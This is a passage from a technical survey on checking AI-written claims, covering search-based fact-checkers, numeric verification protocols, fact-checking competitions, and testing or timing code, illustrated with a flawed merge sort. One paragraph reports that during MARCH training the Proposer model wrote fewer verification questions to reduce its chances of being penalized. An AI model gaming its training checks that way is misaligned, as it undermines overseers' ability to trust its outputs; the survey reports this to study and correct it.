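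In this test, SAFE mainly made the opposite error, rejecting claims that were supported. It rejected 59% of the supported claims and, judging by the published scores, accepted only about 20% of the unsupported ones, compared with 65.6% on FaStFact-Bench. This is probably because a search on a familiar subject nearly always returns something that looks relevant, while a technical claim from a research report rarely matches a snippet. On the same reports, GPT-Researcher, a general research agent, accepted 99% of supported claims but also more than three quarters of unsupported ones, often because a document was on the same topic. A checker tested on biographies may therefore make different kinds of errors on scientific text.

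The labels in this test came from specialists with PhD-level training, who first checked claims in their own fields. Huang and colleagues hid among these 143 claims with known answers, most containing an inserted error, and the specialists got only 60.8% of them right. The specialists then reviewed verdicts and evidence from three successive AI checkers, changing a label only when the new evidence was stronger, and their accuracy rose to 90.9%. They were evidently much better at reviewing evidence than at finding it all themselves. However, two of the three checkers were versions of DeepFact-Eval, so the final labels may favour its way of reasoning.

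### How search checks fail

A checker can wrongly treat an empty search as proof that a claim is false. FActScore made this error when it checked a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty against his Wikipedia page. The claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate* was true, but the evidence was on the film's page, so FActScore marked the claim unsupported. A rejection with no contradicting passage attached is the sign of this error. A builder can require a quotation for every "contradicted" verdict and report all other rejections as unsettled.

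Fact-checking is much harder when the third label, "not enough information", is kept. Kolli, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Fact-Checking that Integrates Knowledge Graphs, Large Language Models*, built a checker that consults DBpedia, a database of facts, and searches the web if the database doesn't settle the claim. Its accuracy on FEVER was 93.1% without the claims given that label and 70.2% with them. Some of that drop comes from the labels themselves, which may only have meant that the evidence was missing from the collection FEVER used. Two annotators reviewed 150 claims labelled "not enough information" for which the system had consistently found evidence, and at least one annotator considered the evidence sufficient for more than 70% of them. Even so, Kolli and colleagues acknowledge that their system has no proper way to report missing evidence.

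A search check can wrongly count copies of the same page as independent confirmation. If three independent pages each have a 10% chance of containing a particular error, the chance that all three contain it is 0.1%. If two are copies of the third, the chance is still 10%. Identical phrasing, a shared footnote or the same odd mistake reveals copying. The check should trace each page to its source and count each source once. Removing repeated links is not enough, because copies usually have different addresses.

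*The page is out of date.* A page that was correct last year may name a minister who has since left office. Signs of this failure are a supporting page older than the period the claim covers, or newer results that reverse the verdict. Claims about the present therefore need a date before the search starts, and the judging model needs each page's date. Even an official record can mislead if it lacks the latest change, as in Shah, Kakade and Patel's test with outdated internet standards.

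A search may return a page that a language model wrote. The page may be accurate, but it may also repeat an error that the model under test makes, since models are trained on much of the same text. If someone has published that model's earlier answers, the check may compare the model's claim with its own output. Missing authors, missing sources and wording very close to the claim are warning signs, although careless people write pages like this too. Following the page's references works better than guessing who wrote it. If they don't lead to a document that someone can inspect, the page should count as weak evidence.

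*The judging model can give the wrong verdict even with enough evidence.* When Zheng, Zheng and colleagues reviewed EAVer's mistakes, they found many cases where the search had returned enough evidence for the right verdict and the model still gave the wrong one. They built 794 training pairs from such cases, changing only the verdicts. Training on these pairs lowered false passes from 38.5% to 34.2% for the Qwen2.5-7B version.

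A builder can test for this by changing the evidence and leaving the claim alone. For the von Neumann claim, the builder would replace 1945 with 1955 throughout the retrieved text. The verdict should then change from "supported" to "contradicted". If it doesn't, the model is probably relying on its memory instead of the retrieved text.

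## Checking numbers by calculation and data lookup

Some numbers need a lookup in recorded data, some need a calculation, and many need both. The right check depends on what could be wrong. The claim that sorting time fell from 3.0 to 2.4 seconds could fail in several ways:

| What is wrong | Example | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The source value | The text has 3.0 seconds where the log has 3.6, or another program was slowing the computer when it logged 3.0. | A lookup catches the copying error. Only a new measurement or an independent source catches the bad log entry. |
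| The choice of values | The 3.0 seconds came from a list of a million items and the 2.4 seconds from a shorter list. | Comparing what each value describes in the data with what the text uses it for |
| The calculation | The writer turned two correct times into the wrong percentage. | Redoing the calculation |

Many errors come from choosing the wrong values. A figure may belong to another company or year, or be in thousands when the text treats it as millions. A percentage may have the wrong denominator (the total it is a share of). For example, "Half of the patients recovered" may be true of the patients who finished a trial but not of all who started it.

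### Recalculating the percentage

The merge sort passage calls the fall from 3.0 to 2.4 seconds a 25% reduction. A few lines of Python show where the 25% probably came from:

```python
before, after = 3.0, 2.4
time_reduction = (before - after) / before   # about 0.20
speed_increase = before / after - 1          # 0.25
```

The time fell by 20%, and the speed rose by 25%. Both calculations are correct, so someone has to specify in the code whether the sentence refers to time or speed. The passage describes a reduction in sorting time, so the claim is false. The writer could correct it to "a 20% reduction in time" or "a 25% increase in speed". Neither calculation is evidence that the measured times were right.

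A language model that writes the checking program can repeat the original mistake in it. Suppose the model calculates a reduction by dividing the difference by the new value instead of the old one. Its program computes (3.0 − 2.4) / 2.4, gets 25%, and confirms the false claim. The program runs without an error message and its arithmetic is right. A model that has already been given the 25% figure may be especially likely to choose a formula that produces it, so it is safer to have the model write the formula before giving it the figure. The builder can also test the program on an easy case. A fall from 10 seconds to 5 is a 50% reduction, but the faulty formula gives 100%.

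A check needs a stated tolerance for rounding. The passage gives times to one decimal place, so 3.0 could stand for anything from 2.95 to 3.05, and 2.4 for anything from 2.35 to 2.45. The true reduction could then be anywhere from about 17% to 23%, so rounding can't explain the stated 25%. But if the logs had 3.04 and 2.36 seconds, a writer could correctly report a 22% reduction, and a check that accepted only 20% would wrongly flag it. Computer arithmetic also adds a small rounding error. Python returns 0.20000000000000004 for the time reduction above, so a test for exact equality with 0.2 fails.

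Percentages and percentage points are also easy to confuse. If an error rate rises from 4% to 5%, it has risen by one percentage point, or by 25%. A check that compares numbers without their units may reject a correct statement or accept a wrong one, so each value should keep its unit throughout the check.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

A simple lookup checks whether a number appears in the data. This catches invented numbers but can miss real numbers taken from the wrong place. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, studied papers by AI research agents, which are language models that run experiments and write up the results. They labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 papers by comparing them with the agents' own files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. A check that only looked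 for the number somewhere in the files accepted 87–95% of these misattributed numbers.

Their own checker also compares the words around a number with the description of each possible source. It then tries similar decoy numbers to see how easily a match could arise by chance. People judged 78 of the 85 claims it certified to be traceable to the right source. But it certified only 23% of all claims, and most of the rest were also traceable (57% in one sample and 72% in the other). The lack of a certificate is therefore a reason to have a person check the claim, not evidence that the claim is wrong. A language model given the same evidence recognised more of the traceable claims, but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

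These papers all came from one benchmark, and the agents' files contain thousands of results, many with the same value. Misattribution may be less common in smaller datasets, but a check that doesn't verify what a number describes will still miss it.

### Giving each number a source

One way to keep numbers tied to their sources is to record the link as the model writes. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, describes a protocol for this:

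1. Software fetches the data and gives each record an identifier. A record contains what was measured, the country or other entity, the date, the value and the unit.
2. The language model writes its answer and puts each number in a tag with the identifier of its record.
3. A separate program finds the record and compares the two values under a stated rule.
4. The display marks matching numbers as verified and puts a warning on those that fail. Numbers without a tag get no mark.

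The model has no control over the mark. If it types a tick or the word "verified" next to a number, the display ignores it.

The rule can demand an exact match, allow rounding to a set number of decimal places, or accept equivalent forms such as 5K for 5,000. It can also allow approximate numbers if the text includes a word such as "about". A displayed value v then passes against a recorded value v* if

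|v − v*| ≤ max(δ, ρ|v*|)

where δ is a fixed margin and ρ is a proportional one. With a recorded value of 5.7, a δ of 0.2 and a ρ of 1%, "about 5.8" passes but a bare "5.8" does not.

The choice of rule matters even for simple answers. In Solatorio's example, a user asks for the growth of the Philippine economy in 2024. The World Bank's figure is 5.69201612823412%, which the model sensibly rounded to 5.69%. The rule requiring an exact match flagged this answer, but a rule that allowed rounding to two decimal places would have accepted it.

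The rounding rule can accept wrong numbers, however, because it rounds both numbers before comparing them. If it rounds to whole numbers, a recorded 5.7% and a displayed 6.4% both become 6%, so the program would mark 6.4% as verified. A builder can fix this by rounding only the recorded value and requiring the displayed number to equal the result.

Misattribution is harder to rule out, because the program only compares values and doesn't check the rest of the sentence. If a model wrote that Indonesia's economy grew by 5.69% and attached the Philippine record, the number would pass. Readers who opened the source details could notice the wrong country, and a further check could compare the country and year in the sentence with those in the record. Solatorio says the mark shows only that the number agrees with a chosen source, which may be wrong.

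The protocol also depends on the model to add the tags. It doesn't yet cover numbers calculated from several records, so the percentage in the merge sort passage would get no mark even if the logs were available. Solatorio proves that the program follows its rules but does not measure how often models tag numbers correctly, so the practical error rate is unknown.

### Working out the expected answer independently

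Checking a calculated number requires a formula as well as source values. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) checks answers to questions about company accounts using filings in XBRL, a format that labels each figure with its meaning, period and unit. One example question is about Apple's total operating expenses in the 2025 financial year. The filing lists $34,550 million for research and development and $27,601 million for selling, general and administrative costs, so the answer should be $62,151 million.

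In VeriFin, a language model first reads the question and proposes which figures and formula to use. Software then finds each figure in the filing by matching its meaning, period and unit. In most cases the filed value overrides any number the model extracted. The formula must come from the question, the filing's own description of how its totals add up, a registry of financial definitions, or a definition in the filing's text. VeriFin doesn't use the answer being checked in any of these steps, which avoids the risk of choosing a formula to fit that answer. If the software can't establish a figure or a formula, VeriFin abstains.

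The last step uses Z3, a program that determines whether a set of conditions can all be true together. For the Apple question, the conditions are

x₁ = 34,550,  x₂ = 27,601,  v = x₁ + x₂,  |v − a| ≤ τ

where a is the answer under test and τ is half a unit in the last place that the filing reports, here 0.5 million. An answer of 62,151 meets all the conditions. An answer of 62,511 doesn't, and Z3 identifies the conditions that conflict. Ordinary code could do a sum this simple, so the hard part is establishing the right figures and formula.

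The tolerance covers rounding in the answer but not in the figures used to calculate it. If a filing lists two costs of 10.4 million each as 10 million, the check adds them up to 20 million. The true total is 20.8 million, so the check would reject the correct rounded answer, 21 million.

Hall and colleagues tested VeriFin on answers from six language models to questions from three datasets. Every accepted answer whose correctness was known was right. FinDVer, one of the alternatives, has a language model read retrieved passages and then decide. VerifierFC generates ten lines of reasoning and uses the verdict from the one that a trained model ranks highest. The largest dataset, XBRLFiling, has 600 questions, and the difference between the methods is clearest on the answers from Qwen3-30B, an open model.

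| Check | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of answers decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model judge | 166 | 87 | 100% |
| FinDVer | 259 | 34 | 100% |
| VerifierFC | 77 | 27 | 28.7% |
| VeriFin | 304 | 0 | 99.7% |

This dataset suits VeriFin unusually well because Hall and colleagues built the questions from the calculations that companies declare in their filings, and VeriFin takes formulas from the same declarations. The registry also includes 19 definitions written specifically for FinanceBench, another of the test sets. On the third test set, TAT-DQA, VeriFin still had no known false passes but abstained on 20% to 38% of the questions, depending on which model answered them. Some of the perfect scores are also based on few cases. For two models on FinanceBench, VeriFin accepted only ten answers each, and ten correct answers out of ten are compatible with a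 true precision as low as 69%.

Whether the check is worth using depends on how accurate the answers already are. GPT-5.5 answered 597 of the 600 XBRLFiling questions correctly. VeriFin rejected all three wrong answers, but also 37 correct ones. Accepting every answer would have meant three errors instead of 37, so the check is worth using here only if accepting a wrong answer is more than about 12 times as bad as rejecting a correct one. GPT-5.5 did less well on TAT-DQA, where a language model judge accepted 31 of its wrong answers. VeriFin accepted none of these, but it rejected 28 correct answers and abstained on 80 of the 403 questions.

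Some of the false alarms occurred because VeriFin chose the wrong values, though its arithmetic with them was correct. In one case, it compared a correct answer for 2025 with figures for 2026. In another, it treated a company's property value after depreciation as the value before depreciation, and then made an adjustment that didn't apply.

The conflicting conditions may also help a model correct itself. When Qwen3-30B received them after wrong answers on XBRLFiling, it got 46.3% right on the next attempt, compared with 6.5% after a general request to try again. The two groups contained different questions, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

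### Running a statement about a table

Some numerical claims contain no digits. "Most people over 70 are retired" is true or false depending on a count. Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, had language models turn such statements into Python functions and ran the functions on the table. For "most", the rule is

most(R, S) is true if |R ∩ S| > ½|R|

where R is the set of rows that the statement is about, S is the set of rows with the stated property, and the bars mean the number of rows. One of their tables lists 15 patients, of whom six are older than 60. Three of those six have cholesterol above 200, so it is false that most of them do, because half is not more than half.

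GPT-5.5 wrote the 100 artificial tables, each with 15 rows. Four open models then each wrote 20 statements per table and a function to check each statement. While writing the functions, the models had access to the column names but not the values, so they had to express a general rule rather than fit the code to the answer.

People labelled the statements from 30 tables for each model, 2,400 statements in all. The functions' results matched the human labels for 91.2% of the statements. Agreement ranged from 79.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, to 97.5% for GPT-OSS-120B, the largest.

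In 172 of the 211 disagreements, the function rejected a statement that people considered true, and in the other 39 it accepted one that they considered false. Eida and colleagues conclude that the automatic scores understate how many statements are true. That holds for this set because about 80% of its statements were true, which left many more statements to reject wrongly than to accept wrongly. The two error rates were nearly equal, since the functions rejected about 9% of the true statements and accepted about 8% of the false ones. With the same error rates, the score would have been too high if fewer than about half of the statements had been true.

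The clearest failures came from Llama 3.1 8B. One function treated "most" as "all", so it rejected the statement that most employees had a performance rating of at least 4.0 because one employee had 3.8. Another had to check whether at least one corn farm used less than 645 kg of fertiliser. It found a farm that used 611 kg, which proves the statement, but reported the farm as a violation. In at least eight cases, the function found no violations but still returned "false".

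Many of these mistakes are easy to catch by running the function on a tiny table first. A function for "most" should accept a table in which two of three rows have the property and reject a table in which only one row does. This test is worth doing even with a strong model, because in this design the same model writes the statement and its check, and it can misunderstand both in the same way.

### Asking for the number again

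Much of the data that a model draws on is in ordinary documents rather than tables or labelled records. In *MARCH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) check numbers from such documents by having one language model play three roles. The Solver answers the user's question from retrieved documents. The Proposer reads that answer and, for each important number, writes a question whose only correct answer is that number. The Checker answers these questions from the documents without seeing the Solver's answer. If the Checker's number differs from the Solver's, the original claim fails.

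Hiding the answer is meant to stop the Checker from agreeing with it automatically. The questions also need enough context. If the Solver wrote that 50 people will take the bar exam in Beijing in 2025, the question must include the city and the year. If the documents give 50 as the figure for 2024 and contain nothing about 2025, the Checker should reply that it can't answer. The method can therefore catch a number that appears in the documents but refers to something else, which a search for the number alone would miss.

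Mistakes can still pass through the question. The prompts require numbers without percent signs, so a rise of 5% and a rise of five percentage points are both written as 5, and only the wording of the question shows which is meant. Because the same model is used for every role, it may also misread a document the same way twice.

Li and colleagues used the method for training. They penalized the model if any number in a response didn't match the Checker's answer, which was decided by a majority vote over several attempts. After training, Llama 3.1 8B gave responses consistent with their documents about 75% of the time on two tests, RAGTruth and FaithBench, up from 55%. On a third, FACTS Grounding, its score rose from 57% to 85% with the better of two training sets. These gains are probably somewhat too high, because they chose which saved version of the model to report by its average score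 on the test sets. The results also measure only the improvement in the Solver's answers, so they don't show how often the Checker's verdicts were right or how much hiding the answer contributed.

During training, the Proposer gradually wrote fewer questions, because a response with fewer questions has fewer chances to fail. This side effect would matter in any similar system. Instructing the Proposer to write at least three questions largely stopped the decline. Software can also count the numbers in a response and compare the total with the number of questions.

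### Numerical claims in public debate

Politicians and social media users don't attach data to their claims, so a checker has to find the evidence before it can calculate anything. CheckThat!, an annual set of fact-checking competitions, tests this with real claims. *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 3 on Fact-Checking Numerical Claims* (V, Setty and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 competition. The organizers collected claims about quantities and dates that professional fact-checkers had already assessed. For each claim, teams received the 100 best-matching pieces of evidence from a prepared collection, which they could also search themselves. Their systems had to label the claim true, false or conflicting, which covers claims that are partly right.

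| Language | Training claims | Test claims | Best macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9,935 | 3,656 | 59.54 |
| Spanish | 1,506 | 1,806 | 50.34 |
| Arabic | 2,191 | 482 | 96.15 |

Calling every English claim false would give a macro F1 of 25.6, the same score as the last-placed team. The LIS team came first in all three languages. It used a language model to break each claim into questions, searched for evidence on each question, and trained a second model to give the verdict. In English, LIS was the only team to beat the organisers' earlier baseline, but the difference was not statistically significant.

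Conflicting claims were the main difficulty. The Arabic data had none, which helps explain the high score there. Their absence can't fully explain the score, because the second-best Arabic system scored only 63.52 on the same two labels. V and colleagues also credit LIS's better search and its use of training instead of prompting alone.

Checking a claim with several parts often requires deciding what to count, which arithmetic can't settle. One claim in the English data is that unemployment in Ohio is 7.2%, but "actually over 10%" if people who have stopped looking for work are included. A system has to find two figures with different definitions and then decide whether "actually" is fair, so it could do every calculation correctly and still choose the wrong label.

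The 2026 competition was meant to improve the reasoning. CheckThat! Lab's *Task 2* (2026) supplies 20 reasoning traces for each training claim. Each trace is a written explanation that ends in a verdict, and the organisers used a language model to generate varied traces. Teams had to rank the traces by usefulness and then give a verdict. The final score combines macro F1 with Recall@5, the share of the useful traces that appear in the top five. If all 20 traces for a claim are useful, the top five can contain only a quarter of them, so a low Recall@5 does not always mean the ranking is poor.

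Sinha and Shrestha (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, report that their team's stronger English system had a macro F1 of 58.98 and a Recall@5 of 24.77. Its macro F1 is almost the same as LIS's in 2025, although the test claims were new, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. There is no sign in these scores that ranking traces produced a large improvement.

This system is also a weak test of whether better reasoning helps. Sinha and Shrestha counted a trace as useful if its verdict was correct, even if the reasoning was poor. They describe the ranking model's input as the claim and the trace's verdict, without the explanation. The model could therefore have learned which claims tend to be false without learning to recognise good reasoning.

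Conflicting claims remained hard for the system, which had an F1 of 12.74 on them, compared with an average of about 82 on true and false claims. A simpler model reached 18.02 on conflicting claims. It scored traces by comparing words and numbers, then combined up to five of the highest scores for each verdict. Combining scores may help when some evidence supports a claim and some contradicts it, because the verdict no longer depends on a single trace.

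Splitting the claims into parts lowered macro F1 from 58.98 to 55.79. The training method may have contributed, because each part kept the label of the whole claim. If a false claim combined a correct figure with an invented one, the model was trained to label the correct figure false.

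## Checking claims about algorithms by tests, timing and proof

The merge sort passage contains two claims about the code itself: that it runs in O(n log n) time, and that it keeps equal items in their original order. Both are false, even though the function sorts correctly. Running it on a few short lists of numbers would reveal neither mistake, so the check has to suit the claim:

| What the claim is about | Example | Suitable check |
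|---|---|---|
| The output for one input | `merge_sort([3, 1, 2])` returns `[1, 2, 3]`. | Run the code on that input. |
| A property for all inputs | `merge_sort` keeps equal items in order. | Tests on many random inputs can refute it. A proof can establish it. |
| Running time | `merge_sort` runs in O(n log n) time. | Timing at growing sizes can cast doubt on it. Analysis or a proof can establish it. |
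| Documented behaviour | Python guarantees that `sorted` keeps equal items in order. | Search the documentation for the version in use. |

Running code can't show which behavior a library's documentation guarantees. In Python 3.6, a test would have confirmed that dictionaries kept their entries in the order they were added, but the release notes described this ordering as an implementation detail that programmers should not rely on. It became a guarantee only in version 3.7.

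### Testing the merge sort function

An example test runs the function on one input and compares the result with a known answer. A property test generates hundreds of random inputs and checks a rule that should hold for all of them. For sorting, the rule is that the output is in order and contains exactly the same items as the input. Without the check for the same items, a function that always returns an empty list would pass. `merge_sort` passes both checks.

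Tests on plain integers can't reveal whether equal items change order. Sorting `[2, 1, 2]` gives `[1, 2, 2]` whichever 2 comes first, and nobody can tell the two apart. The test needs items with a label that the comparison ignores:

```python
class Item:
    def __init__(self, value, label):
        self.value, self.label = value, label
    def __lt__(self, other):        # Python uses this for "<"
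        return self.value < other.value

items = [Item(2, "first"), Item(1, "only"), Item(2, "second")]
print([item.label for item in merge_sort(items)])
# ['only', 'second', 'first']
```

The two items with value 2 have swapped places, and this one result is enough to refute the claim. They swapped because the condition in the line `if left[0] < right[0]` is false when the two values are equal, so the function takes the item from the right half. This happens at every merge, so equal items come out in the reverse of their original order.

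It is easy to write a version of this test that misses the fault. With pairs such as `(2, "a")` and `(2, "b")`, Python compares the second parts when the first parts are equal, so the pairs don't count as equal and the function leaves them in order. The call `merge_sort([1, 1.0])` does return `[1.0, 1]`, but an automatic comparison with `[1, 1.0]` would pass because Python treats the two lists as equal.

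### Wrong code that passes and correct code that fails

Coding benchmarks grade model-written code with a fixed set of tests, so they show how often tests miss faults. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a task on the web framework Django. The code had to hand a database password to another program, which accepts only text, so a password stored as a number needed converting. The original test used only the password "secret", and 25 patches (proposed code changes) passed without the conversion.

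To find such gaps, SWE-ABS adds tests for lines that the existing tests never run. It also has a language model write plausible but wrong patches and then write tests that reject them. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from real software projects, the new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, or 20%. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, dropping it to fifth place. An earlier project, *UTBoost* (2025), found inadequate tests in only 26 of the benchmark's tasks. On those tasks, 15.7% of the patches that had passed were wrong.

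In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a model read each solution before it writes any tests. The model compares the code with the task description and writes a test for each fault it suspects. Software keeps only the tests that the benchmark's reference solution passes, and a second model rejects any that check for more than the description requires.

In one task, the code had to let programmers assign values to a list in reverse order. One solution wrote each value into the list before reading the next. This works if the new values come from a different list, which was the only case the official tests covered. Assigning the list [1, 2, 3] to itself in reverse should give [3, 2, 1], but this code gives [1, 2, 1].

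TestJack rejected 34.4% of the solutions that had passed (1,545 of 4,487). The share ranged from 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified to 53.6% on SWE-Marathon, which supplied only 28 solutions. Four fifths of the rejected solutions came from DeepSWE, so the overall figure mostly reflects that benchmark.

The tests that found these faults can also be wrong. Yao and colleagues ran SWE-ABS on three benchmarks, audited its rejections, and confirmed only about half of them. If the same share were correct on SWE-bench Verified, about 10% of the patches there would be wrong instead of 20%. That would be close to TestJack's 7.6%, although the two projects examined patches from different models.

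False passes seem rarer when a task defines the correct output exactly. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) examined 20,375 programs that AtCoder, a programming contest site, had accepted. Tests from one coding agent showed that 589 of them (2.9%) were wrong. Combining five sets of generated tests raised the count to at least 906 (4.4%).

Tests can also reject correct code, usually because they require a detail that the task never mentioned. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI describes an audit of the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken.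 That estimate includes tasks with unclear instructions or tests that check too little, as well as tasks with tests that are too strict.

The two kinds of error can cancel out in an average score. *CodeAssay* (2026) repaired a benchmark's tests, task descriptions and reference solutions, then graded 1,890 programs again. The verdict changed for 170 of them (9%), but the number of passes rose by only four because 83 went from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass.

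### Tests written by language models

Text that contains code seldom comes with tests, so a checking procedure usually has a model write them. An example test pairs an input with an expected result, which the model can get wrong. *Aligning Requirement for Large Language Model's Code Generation* (2025) compared model-written tests with reference solutions and found that 60% to 73% of the tests were correct on average, depending on the model and benchmark. If 70% of tests are correct and their errors are independent, a correct function has only a 17% chance of passing five tests. Newer models probably write better tests, but one failed test is still weak evidence against the code until someone has checked the expected result.

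The survey *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) warns that a model that writes tests from the code may also copy the code's mistakes. In the merge sort example, the model could trace the code, find that the labels come out as "only", "second", "first", and record that as the expected result. The test would then pass because of the fault. Giving the model the claim without the code is safer. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that a description of the intended behaviour helped models write better tests, but the tests still did not catch faults reliably.

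For sorting, a builder can avoid model-written answers. Python's `sorted` keeps equal items in their original order, so a program can generate random labelled items, sort them with both `merge_sort` and `sorted`, and compare the order of the labels.

Model-written tests are worse at exposing slow code than wrong answers. In *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025), GPT-4.1 scored 42.0% at exposing programs that gave wrong answers and 20.9% at exposing programs that were too slow. A small input is often enough to produce a wrong answer, but exposing slow code takes a large input, often with a particular structure.

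### Timing the function

The O(n log n) claim is false because of `pop(0)`. A Python list stores its items in a row, so removing the first one means moving all the others forward one place. Each move is very fast, so the extra time hardly shows on short lists.

The doubling test compares the running time T for n items with the time for 2n. If the time grows in proportion to n log n, the ratio should be

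T(2n) / T(n) = 2n log₂(2n) / (n log₂ n) = 2(1 + 1/log₂ n)

If the time to process a list of n items grows with n log₂ n, doubling n from 1,024 to 2,048 multiplies the time by (2,048 × 11) / (1,024 × 10) = 2.2. For larger lists, this ratio falls slowly towards 2. If the time grows with the square of n, the ratio is (2n)² / n² = 4 at every size.

The table applies the test to `merge_sort` using invented but plausible timings. The calculation assumes n log₂ n ordinary steps at 100 nanoseconds each and n²/2 moves from `pop(0)` at 0.1 nanoseconds each.

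| n | Time for n items | Time for 2n items | Ratio | Ratio expected for n log n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1.08 ms | 2.46 ms | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 65,536 | 0.32 s | 1.08 s | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| 1,048,576 | 57 s | 224 s | 3.9 | 2.1 |

At about a thousand items, the difference between 2.3 and 2.2 could easily be noise, so a tester who stopped there would accept the claim. The test should therefore continue up to the largest lists the computer can sort in a reasonable time, with several runs at each size.

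Timing can't prove a bound, because an O(n log n) bound applies to every input above some size, and a test tries only a few of them. The ratio may start to rise just beyond the largest list tested. Some inputs may also take much longer than others of the same size. For example, simple versions of quicksort, another sorting method, are fast on shuffled lists but take quadratic time on lists that are already in order.

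A high ratio doesn't quite disprove the claim either, since a long list may no longer fit in the processor's fastest memory. But it is a good reason to count the operations in the code. When `merge_sort` merges two halves of a shuffled list, emptying each half one item at a time takes about n²/8 moves, so the last merge takes about n²/4. The smaller merges bring the total to about n²/2, so the function is quadratic.

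Replacing the merging step fixes both faults:

```python
    merged = []
    i = j = 0
    while i < len(left) and j < len(right):
        if right[j] < left[i]:
            merged.append(right[j])
            j += 1
        else:
            merged.append(left[i])
            i += 1
    return merged + left[i:] + right[j:]
```

The new code keeps a position in each half instead of removing items, and takes the left item when two are equal.

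A tester could check whether the function caused the fall from 3.0 to 2.4 seconds by alternating timed runs of the old and new code, so that other programs slow both equally. The passage doesn't include the old code, so the check should return no verdict.

### How reliable measured bounds are

Chambon, Roziere and colleagues automated this kind of timing for Python functions (*BigO(Bench)*, 2025). Their program enlarges an example input in several ways, measures each run, and finds which curve best fits the times, with a preference for simple curves. They describe the result as an empirical estimate, not a proof. The estimate matched a human's label for 84% of 125 functions. They had already removed functions with unstable results, so the estimates probably match less often on ordinary code.

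They also asked language models to predict the bound by reading the code. The best, a version of DeepSeek-R1, was right 64% of the time, while always answering O(n) would have scored 40%. These models are now old. The timing program supplied the answers that counted as correct, so some of the models' apparent mistakes may have been errors in those answers.

The choice of inputs matters as much as the measurements. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) built ShadowProbe to find functions that slow down sharply on unfavourable inputs. It has a language model write several input generators, keeps the one that makes the running time grow fastest, then times the function on inputs of increasing size. Xie and colleagues tested it on 281 functions from Python's email module, 69 of which reviewers had identified as having this weakness.

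| Method | Slow functions found, out of 69 | Other functions wrongly flagged, out of 212 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing, several input generators | 49 | 27 |
| Timing, one input generator | 37 | 25 |
| No timing | 5 | 7 |

The model in these tests was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and a stronger one might find more by reading alone. Even with timing, the tool missed 20 slow functions, and about a third of those it flagged were fine. In five large software projects, it found 162 cases that Xie and colleagues reviewed and considered real. The projects' maintainers had confirmed 84 of them. One recurring cause was `pop(0)` inside a loop.

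Xie and colleagues also note that the same code can have different bounds in different versions of Python. Repeatedly adding text to the end of a string often takes close to linear time in CPython, the standard version, but can take quadratic time in PyPy. A claim about running time may therefore need to specify the implementation to be checkable.

### Judging explanations of code

Some explanations of code include nothing that a checker can run. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Correctness*, studied how well judges assess such reasoning. They collected 732 pieces of reasoning that models had produced while writing, summarising or debugging code, each with a human label for whether it was correct.

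They first examined 1,069 cases in which three existing methods had given the wrong verdict. In 709 of these, faulty reasoning had received a high score. One method had the judge write its own reference answer and compare the reasoning with it. Of the errors this caused, 97% were false passes, because the judge's answer could contain the same mistake as the reasoning.

The paper's own judge, VERA, can search the web to check technical claims, such as what a library function does. It then lowers the score if the reasoning ignored an ambiguity in the task. The table shows the chance that a judge scored a correct piece of reasoning above an incorrect one; guessing would give 50%.

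| Task behind the reasoning | Plain judge | VERA without search | VERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing functions | 54% | 65% | 69% |
| Fixing problems in software projects | 51% | 48% | 64% |
| Summarising code | 50% | 63% | 71% |
| Finding bugs | 53% | 67% | 72% |

Search helped on all four tasks. The largest gain, on reasoning about software projects, is also the least certain, because only 21 of the 111 pieces of reasoning were correct. VERA without search still beat the plain judge on the other three tasks, so some of the improvement came from its instructions. All the judges in the table used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and a current model may need to look up fewer facts.

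VERA doesn't run code, which limits which claims it can check. It could find by searching that `pop(0)` moves all the remaining items, but to learn what `merge_sort` does with equal items, a judge has to run the function or follow its logic.

### Running a program to decide whether it is valid

A program can run without an error message and still compute the wrong thing. In *Solver to System*, Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice such errors in programs that simulate heat, waves and fluids. They took 32 working simulations and made a faulty copy of each, for example by reversing a sign. Versions with different comments and variable names brought the total to 256 programs. Two Gemini models first judged each program by reading it. The models could then run it or analyse its results, up to six times in all, before giving a final verdict.

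Running the programs improved accuracy most for the models that had been least accurate when they only read them. Accuracy rose by 9.3 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning switched off, and by 1.9 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash at its high reasoning setting, which had already reached 93%. The models were not tested on a second reading without tools, so part of the gain may have come from thinking about each program twice.

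A model sometimes correctly rejected a program without finding the fault. When Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning correctly rejected a program, 31% of its explanations missed every real fault and 21% included a false statement about the code. Without reasoning, the same model reported that one simulation produced undefined values, but attributed the problem to a correct formula when the real fault was a reversed sign elsewhere.

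A third model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded these explanations. An expert reviewed 20 of them and disputed two of the six that Gemini 3.1 Pro had marked as containing false statements, so the 21% may be somewhat high. Gemini 3.7 Flash did much better, naming at least one real fault every time it correctly rejected a program.

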